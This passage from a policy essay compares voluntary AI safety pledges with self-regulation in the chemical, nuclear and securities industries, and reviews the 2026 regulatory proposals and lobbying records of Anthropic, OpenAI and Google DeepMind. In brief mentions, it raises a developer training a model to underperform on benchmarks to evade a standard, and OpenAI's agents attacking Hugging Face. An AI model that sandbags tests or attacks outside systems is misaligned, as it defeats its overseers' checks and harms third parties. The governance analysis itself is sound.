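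The two declarations partly fit this pattern. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon took part in the Dumfries House process but did not sign the Paris Call. Taking part was a small commitment, since it required no signature, and the invitation was attractive. In ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI pointed to the appeal of Buckingham Palace and to Britain's independence from the race between the United States and China.

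Wording only partly explains which companies signed. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, even though both had signed the more demanding Seoul commitments. Their reasons are unclear, but the host, the other signatories and relations with Washington may have mattered. The Seoul commitments still attracted 16 companies, probably because each could choose its own thresholds and publish them months later.

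### Preparing the ground for later rules

Defenders of broad declarations can argue that agreement on language must come before agreement on rules. Thesis9 makes part of this case, noting that campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote the Dumfries House Principles back at companies that welcomed them. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now have to turn the principles into practice, which for him means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring it, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong.

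Shared language is most useful to legislators when it defines something. If the Paris signatories agreed on what counts as a serious loss-of-control incident, a later law could require companies to report one within, say, three days, and several countries could use the same definition. A common format for test results would help in the same way. The Dumfries House Principles offer legislators less. Their right of appeal to a human is specific enough to put in a law, but European data protection law has contained a similar right since 2018.

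The record so far also counts against the argument. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, but no federal law followed. The Paris signatories wrote that earlier efforts, including Seoul, had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation", but they produced another voluntary declaration.

After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes leaders will ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester that November, ABC News reports. Thesis9, again citing Politico, adds that he thinks waiting until the summit would be too slow.

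The United States and China both belong to the G20, so an agreement there could bring in the two most important countries missing from the Paris Call. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a clause that the Paris signatories would have accepted.

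## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and securities

Companies in other industries have made similar promises for decades, so researchers have been able to study the results. American chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers each have a private body that is supposed to hold its members to shared standards. The chemical programme did badly at first, the nuclear one is widely considered a success, and the brokers' body has so much legal backing that some people doubt it counts as self-regulation.

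### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most people did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that seem unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control, as Jennifer Nash points out, and by then the chemical industry had such a reputation.

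The chemical industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures rather than results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but it chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

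Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled no members in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the leniency, since it limits how far competitors can punish each other.

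King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used a federal register in which factories must report their toxic chemical emissions, and followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Of the roughly 1,500 companies that owned these facilities, only 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, so the rest served as a comparison group.

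King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity rather than using total tonnage, because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others. A pound of the most dangerous kind, such as arsenic, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly harmless solvent. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and compared each plant with that figure, since large plants emit more than small ones.

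Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly relative to their industry. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

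King and Lenox also found that after 1990, other things being equal, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by less than two points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to cut emissions at companies outside it, perhaps by drawing campaigners' and regulators' attention to them.

The study did not cover accidents to workers, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement since joining even if Responsible Care had contributed nothing to it.

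### What outside certification changed

As the law became stricter, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002, according to Quality Digest. Outsiders were calling for independent oversight, and the association's members argued intensely about whether to accept it. In its reply to the research, reported in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify.

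The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification of the whole programme compulsory from 2005. King and Lenox had hoped for something like this, as they thought self-regulation might need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

Certification does not seem to have made the plants safer. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. It compared the change in accidents after 2005 at members' facilities with the change at non-members' facilities, so that a general improvement in safety would not be credited to the programme. It found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

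Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, certification plausibly achieves little, because an auditor's confirmation that a company follows its procedures doesn't help much if the procedures don't require any particular result. Auditors under the White House accord will have the same problem.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits and that members have cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. These figures cover only members. Without a comparison group like the one King and Lenox used, they can't show whether Responsible Care caused the reduction.

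### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and all American nuclear utilities belong to it.

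INPO's inspections are much more demanding than a signed self-assessment. INPO describes them in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which it wrote jointly with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. Inspectors evaluate each plant about every two years. A full review takes a team of 18 to 25 experts, who watch the staff at work and put the control-room crew through simulated emergencies. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and reports the results to the utility's chief executive.

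Many of the inspectors work for other utilities. INPO expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025, in addition to its staff of about 375, some of whom are also on loan. These inspectors know what a badly run plant looks like, and they can take good ideas back to their own utilities.

Members may not pass INPO's inspection reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. INPO argues that employees would speak less frankly to inspectors if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The reports still put pressure on weak operators, because the industry's chief executives take part in INPO and don't want their peers to see them as endangering everyone else. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success mainly to this involvement and to the harsh but private reviews.

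A poor review can also raise what a utility pays for insurance, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer sponsored by the utilities. In 1991 the insurer covered damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity. Other members help pay for a careless member's accident, so they have a financial reason to want strict inspections.

If a member still refuses to fix a serious problem, INPO can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO has no legal power over the utilities.

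The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, inspects them itself and fines operators that break its rules. King and Lenox repeat the political scientist Joseph Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, finds a violation that the operator has not reported, INPO must make sure that the NRC learns about it. King and Lenox write that, by the time of their study, INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

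### How good is the evidence for INPO?

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed study of INPO, Rees judged the organization a surprising success. The industry's record did improve greatly. According to Claims Journal, American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years. In a joint report, the NRC and INPO put radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents near their lowest levels ever.

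We can't easily tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was pressing for safer plants at the same time. Operators also earn more when their reactors run without interruption. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not work.

INPO also somewhat reduced public oversight. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC chose not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings, unlike the NRC's notices, were not public, so people outside the industry might not have heard about the problems. In 1982 the NRC also cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. GAO found no evidence that the NRC still relied on INPO in place of its own inspections, but a regulator short of money could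 be tempted to.

The same approach fails more easily when the body that sets the standards also lobbies for the industry, which INPO does not do. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards while campaigning against costly regulation. An industry representative told the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

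The commission also found that between 2004 and 2009 the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. This suggests that the rules and the local safety culture mattered more than the companies' good intentions.

### Securities: a private body with the law behind it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms. It is a private organisation funded by fees from the firms it oversees, but it originated in a 1938 law, according to the think tank Third Way. It took its present form in 2007, when two older regulatory bodies merged. At the end of 2024 it oversaw 3,249 firms and 634,508 brokers, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure*.

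FINRA writes rules, checks whether firms follow them and monitors trading for signs of abuse. It can fine a firm or bar a person from the industry. Anyone who wants to run a brokerage firm has to join, as InvestmentNews' *Finra* (2017) explains, so a firm that loses its membership can't carry on its business. A chemical company expelled from Responsible Care could have stayed in business and would have lost only the use of a logo and access to some meetings.

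The government also supervises FINRA closely. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves or rejects FINRA's proposed rules, and FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC. The SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's operations in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024). It also reviews some of FINRA's examinations of individual firms to see whether FINRA missed anything.

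FINRA therefore needs government backing to police brokers. If the law did not make membership compulsory, a broker who disliked a fine could resign and continue trading. Hester Peirce argued in a 2015 paper, *Not Self-Regulation after All*, that FINRA has a monopoly but is not accountable to the public, Congress, the president or the courts. The SEC inspects FINRA, which partly answers her objection, but the public can't see most of the findings.

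Others think FINRA is still too private. At a House hearing in March 2026, the Democrat Brad Sherman asked whether the SEC should absorb it (Longo, 2026, *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC*). Neither side has a clean test of how well FINRA works. GAO examined whether the SEC was supervising FINRA properly, not whether FINRA reduces cheating by brokers, and there is no comparison group of brokers outside the system.

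### How the labs compare

The table sets the three programmes beside the White House accord, the most recent safety agreement that all the leading American labs have signed.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | FINRA | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | All US nuclear utilities | All brokerage firms serving the public | Six companies |
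| Who checks | The company itself | INPO staff and other operators | FINRA's examiners | The company and an auditor it chooses |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, apparently unused | Suspension, higher insurance costs or a report to the NRC | A fine or a ban from the industry | None |
| Government behind it | No agency enforced the codes | NRC | SEC | A task force without statutory authority |

The main similarity between the labs and the nuclear operators is that both groups are small. In a small group, each member can see that its conduct affects the others, and none can go unnoticed. But INPO includes every American operator, while the accord leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and all the Chinese developers.

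The next condition is a shared reputation, which the labs only partly have. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the oil spill commission thought an oil industry equivalent of INPO could work because the whole industry's reputation depends on its worst performers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage every lab in a similar way.

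Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. By contrast, an accident at one AI lab has so far done little visible harm to the others. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A lab can even gain from a rival's accident by presenting itself as the safer choice. A disaster at one lab may harm the others, but an agreement that becomes workable only then would come too late to prevent that disaster.

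Competition is also much fiercer in AI than in nuclear power. King and Lenox attribute INPO's success partly to government regulation that limited competition between utilities when it began. Some utilities now compete and still share safety information, so cooperation can survive some rivalry. But Trout describes the AI labs as being in an existential race for market share. An engineer who spent two weeks inspecting a rival lab could learn things worth billions of dollars, and a rule against using that knowledge would be hard to enforce.

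Embedded evaluators from METR or Accenture avoid this problem because they don't work for a rival. They are the labs' closest equivalent to INPO's inspectors, but the labs admit them by choice, and there is no agreed standard for a well-run lab. INPO has had more than four decades to develop one for reactors.

Confidentiality would also work differently for AI labs. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but NRC inspectors at each plant have access to them, and in 1990 the NRC began requiring these inspectors to read every evaluation. If a lab's auditor reports only to the lab, nobody with the power to act against the lab will see a confidential audit.

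It would be hard even to tell whether an AI programme was failing. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because federal law required factories both inside and outside the programme to report their emissions. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Researchers have no comparable figures for the AI labs, so they mostly count published policies, a measure on which Responsible Care would have scored well.

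### Can the nuclear model transfer?

*Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on the risks of AI development, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. Some critics reject such comparisons because nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, which they say AI lacks. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that its comparison is with civilian power stations. This answers only part of the objection, because a power station is also a large object fixed in one place, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and run them elsewhere.

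Insurance might transfer more easily than peer inspection. Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, to cover a few major labs against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Such an insurer would have reason to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Setting premiums would be harder than it is for reactors, because nobody has much experience of pricing an AI catastrophe. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but he thinks lawmakers would have to require the insurance.

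The largest difference is the lack of a regulator. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later summarised the research as showing that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. They also tend to use third parties to check compliance and provide a forum for revising the rules. The labs have forums and are acquiring third parties, but no agency backs the White House accord as the NRC backs INPO.

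Writers on AI governance have reached similar conclusions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, though it could help build the expertise and institutions that formal regulation needs. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four ways to govern AI systems in use, because several technical safeguards mean little unless a trusted outsider certifies them. It ranks last partly because the paper's definition excludes any industry scheme with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. AI companies could therefore do better than the self-regulation the paper describes, without waiting for a law, if they gave such auditors real independence.

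The companies would still need a way to stop members from leaving. The standards authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been planning is based on FINRA, but unless membership is compulsory, a lab that failed its tests could leave and keep selling the same model.

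## Why AI companies ask governments for a common standard

A lab can't opt out of a law the way it can leave an agreement with its rivals. Between 10 June and 14 July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for governing frontier AI. All three wanted the United States to lead. They disagreed mainly about whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model.

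### The plans of June and July

The first plan came from Dario Amodei, who had previously asked only for transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, so a more detailed law might have missed them. Then Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could seriously threaten computer security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei now compares frontier models to aeroplanes and asks for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it.

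Under his plan, a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. It could use this power only for the four dangers, with protections against political favouritism.

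Demis Hassabis prefers a body like FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that the industry pay for most of it, the federal government oversee it, and its board include independent experts and open-source representatives. The body would choose benchmarks, and any lab whose model scored high enough would count as a frontier lab.

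At first, these labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration and rival labs, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His plan led to the standards authority that three of the labs have since been trying to set up.

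In the *Financial Times* of 1 July, Sam Altman proposed "a US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would also provide impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, alongside global aviation safety rules and international financial standards, so the label "IAEA for AI" in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) is too narrow.

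Altman thought the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", but SiliconANGLE describes enforcement as the open question. Losing access to American AI would hurt a lab that can build its own much less than a country that can't, unless the forum could also shut the lab out of markets, which is how Axios interprets the plan.

OpenAI's blueprint for American law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that already runs some voluntary tests, to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but could not block a launch. If the center missed a legal deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty.

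Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this rule is weakest when the center has many models to evaluate. If five labs submit models at once and the center can finish only two evaluations in the time allowed, the other three models could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan would rather give the center a limited extension.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman's forum | OpenAI's blueprint |
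|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency or authorised private testers | A standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Impartial experts would analyse capabilities and risks | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| What triggers a test | Computing power above a threshold | Benchmark scores above a threshold | None reported | Being among the most capable models, with the threshold still to be set |
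| Who decides on release | The company, unless the government blocks it | The company at first; later the model must pass | Left open | The company |
| Government's power | Block or reverse a release | Oversee the body, and later keep failed models off the US market | Take part in setting the rules | Require the test, but not stop the launch |

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) says that all three leaders want a body that can restrict access to dangerous models. Amodei's plan and the later stage of Hassabis's include such a body, but OpenAI's blueprint rules out that power for the American evaluator.

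The difference would matter if a lab's testers warned, a week before launch, that its model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Amodei's regulator could forbid the launch. Under Hassabis's plan, the lab could ignore the warning during the voluntary stage but not afterwards. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the lab could go ahead if it published the finding and its response. Fear of lawsuits might still stop the lab, but Khan notes that holding a company liable after a catastrophe does not undo the harm.

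It also matters whether a standard applies to models based on their training compute or their benchmark scores. A regulator can estimate computing power before training starts, but a developer may find a way to build an equally dangerous model with less of it and stay below the threshold. Benchmark tests would identify that model, but only after it has been built, and a developer could train it to do badly on them to avoid the standard.

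### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's demands grew over the next five months. His November essay, the second on pacing, outlines a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

1. A company must assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
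2. Government agencies or testers they license must examine frontier models. The government may block a release and may also block internal training or use.
3. Every frontier company must give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
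5. The law must moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The June plan covered the release of a model, whereas the November outline also covers what a company does with a model it never releases. A lab could do a lot of automated AI research without releasing anything, so a rule about releases alone would miss one of the dangers Amodei worries about most. He wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials can't decide arbitrarily or in secret.

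He also addresses pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He argues that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

### OpenAI's latest position, and the other companies

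OpenAI also moved toward supporting government rules over the summer. On 29 July Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). On 9 September Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) calls for independent assessments, stronger security and incident reports. He also wants a law that makes companies monitor their models for misaligned behavior and promptly notify any organisation that their models break into during development.

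*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds a mandatory evaluation of a model's alignment before deployment. Lehane's text describes such an evaluation as a step OpenAI took with its own Astra model. Lehane wants governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, which goes further than the June blueprint, but he does not ask for a regulator that can block a release.

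A week later Lehane supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its first cosponsors. The bill would impose greater duties on larger developers and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

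OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about another attempt to write a bill. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed Hassabis's proposal, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Axios heard in July that Mark Zuckerberg was writing his own memo. In September, Meta produced the draft of the White House accord.

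Amazon and Nvidia do not appear to have published comparable plans, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in December 2025 that separate state rules would bring the industry to a halt and that a single federal standard would be wiser. Nvidia also has a reason to dislike part of Amodei's programme, because he wants strict controls on chip sales to China.

### What a company gains from a law

The two-company example illustrates the first benefit. A large enough penalty for going fast makes both companies careful and leaves both better off, so a completely selfish company would ask for one, as long as its rival faced it too.

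Amodei writes that even if most companies behave well, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Altman says his forum could guard against commercial pressure that leads to unsafe racing, and Hassabis describes the labs as being in an intense race. Their argument is believable, but it supports a law with real penalties better than one that lets a lab overrule the evaluator.

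A law could also solve the labs' antitrust problem. If Congress limited the pace of development, the labs would not have to agree on a limit among themselves. A supervised body like FINRA also offers some protection, since the Supreme Court has held that close supervision by the securities regulator can rule out antitrust claims over the same conduct. That protection may be part of the appeal of Hassabis's plan, under which the body could coordinate a slowdown. A body that the labs ran without government oversight would have much less certain protection.

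OpenAI has said openly that it wants a single rule in place of many. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, of a "patchwork of state rules" and counted about 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Its blueprint would have Congress copy the best state laws on frontier safety and then pre-empt state laws on the same risks, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In the meantime, it has encouraged important states to pass matching laws, which would have much the same effect as a national law, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*.

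It is reasonable for a company to want a common standard. If five states each required a safety report in a different format, a lab would do a lot of extra paperwork without making its model any safer. But Khan warns that the public could lose working state laws before the federal system is ready. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while the center would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace them.

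The evidence that companies want relief from lawsuits is weaker. Amodei rejects such relief, and OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", meaning general immunity for companies that follow the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI would still benefit from knowing what the law expects of them. OpenAI's wording does not rule out a narrower immunity, and Khan notes that the blueprint leaves unclear whether compliance would protect a company or merely count as evidence that it had been careful.

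Public trust is an easier motive to document because OpenAI admits to it. OpenAI's Lehane writes that a technical lead "will matter little" if people and institutions don't trust AI enough to adopt it. Customers have more reason to believe an inspector the company doesn't pay than test results the company publishes itself.

Finally, a company may ask for a moderate law to avoid a worse one. OpenAI published its blueprint the week Altman was due to meet Senator Bernie Sanders about the senator's plan to take half the equity of the frontier labs for a public wealth fund. The government had also begun to improvise regulation. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and then had OpenAI restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. A lab could well prefer a strict rule it can plan for to an order without warning.

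That can't fully explain Amodei's plan, which he published two days before the order against Anthropic. His November outline came a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. President Trump could still veto any bill, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto any AI regulation. A chief executive can therefore ask for a demanding law without much risk of having to obey it soon, though this doesn't show that Amodei is insincere.

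### Two kinds of regulatory capture

Critics usually accuse established companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out. The cost of compliance is largely fixed, so it burdens small companies most. If testing, audits and lawyers cost a developer $30 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab with $30 billion in revenue and 30% for a challenger with $100 million. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the necessary lawyers, security teams and government contacts.

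Exempting small developers does not fully solve this problem. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. The start-up would lose its exemption once it could take customers from the leading companies.

The leading labs may also help write the test that a law would rely on. OpenAI wants the center to work with frontier developers on measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly using data the developers supply. Khan argues that whoever defines this test decides what counts as dangerous. A law that looks neutral could then favour the companies that shaped the test, and few members of Congress would be able to tell.

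Developers of open models cannot screen what users ask or withdraw a model after release. If a standard required safeguards that users could not remove, almost no open model would meet it, and customers would lose a cheap alternative to the closed models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell.

Companies can also capture a regulator by getting a law that is too weak. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would leave the leading labs freer than before, while letting them tell the public that the government regulates them. In April, critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to the headline of *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026).

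Amodei's plan is easier to criticize for burdening challengers, since his regulator could keep their models off the market. OpenAI's is easier to criticize as weak, because it combines pre-emption with an evaluator that can't block a model. An early draft of the House legislation shows that weakness is a real danger. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

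### How the companies answer

They mainly reply that the rules would apply only at the frontier. Lehane wants them to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories", and Hassabis would exempt every model below his benchmark threshold. This is a good answer for a small company that builds an app on someone else's model.

It is also a partial answer to the tollbooth objection. If training a competitive model costs $1 billion, then $30 million of compliance adds 3%, which is unlikely to stop a company that can raise the billion. The objection becomes serious if somebody learns to build such a model for $50 million. Amodei's threshold, which depends on computing power, might then exempt the newcomer, but this would also exempt a dangerous model. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover the model, but its small developer would have to pay for compliance. A government could avoid this choice at fairly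 little expense by paying for small developers' testing.

Lehane says that frontier safety rules should not become a policy against open weights. He points out that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response. Hassabis would apply the same test to open and closed models. Open developers would still find the test harder to pass, but this is not necessarily a sign of regulatory capture. People can remove an open model's safeguards, and an honest regulator with no ties to the labs would have to take that into account.

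Better institutions would reduce the risk further. Khan suggests that the public body publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over them. Because there are only about five frontier labs, she thinks government staff could do the testing themselves, which would avoid using auditors whom the labs pay. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the companies' offer to help set standards, but also involve civil society and make the standards enforceable.

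The best evidence against the charge that AI companies want to control their regulators is a request that would hurt the company making it. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and victims to remain free to sue. A company trying to control its regulator would be unlikely to ask for 50 more regulators. His proposed limit on the speed of AI progress is weaker evidence, because slowing everyone down could also help the leading company keep its lead.

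### What the companies did about state laws

Companies have had several chances to support binding rules, so their past lobbying is a useful check on these requests. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety testing, outside audits and incident reports for frontier models, and protected whistleblowers. OpenAI asks for all four measures in its 2026 blueprint, but it opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate AI instead. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

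| | On state laws, 2024–2025 | Request in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 and at first SB 53, California's later transparency law | State laws for now, then a federal law that pre-empts them |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes to SB 1047, then cautiously favoured it; supported SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A federal floor that states can exceed |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | A standards body whose tests later become compulsory |
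| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | A voluntary accord that might become law |

On 9 September, Lehane endorsed four more California bills, including one on the standards that AI auditors must meet. He wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered its position on some of them because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. New evidence is a good reason to change position, and Amodei gives much the same reason for asking for more than transparency.

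OpenAI's position has followed the political climate. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. By March 2025, under a new administration, the leading companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and competition with China, according to *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (Axios, 2025). Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified in the Senate that May. Doing away with regulation topped the industry's "wish list" for that hearing, according to a news caption reproduced with *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026).

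Weeks later, Congress considered banning state AI regulation for ten years without setting federal rules in its place. Press reports said that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for the ban. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Support for the ban is hard to reconcile with a sincere wish for binding rules, since the ban would have left most AI companies with neither state nor federal ones.

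Anthropic's record matches its requests better than the other companies' records match theirs. But it hesitated over SB 1047, the strictest of these bills. It asked California to remove some of the state's powers to act before any harm had occurred, though Amodei now wants a government that can act before harm occurs.

### Political money

The companies and their executives have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light regulation and a single national standard, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own political committees that year to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports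 candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

Leading the Future, to which Brockman gave his own money, chose Alex Bores as the first candidate to oppose. Bores is a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI now lists among the laws it has supported. OpenAI is not responsible for every cause Brockman supports, but other legislators thinking of sponsoring such a bill will probably pay more attention to what happened to Bores than to OpenAI's list.

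## Laws that turn company promises into duties

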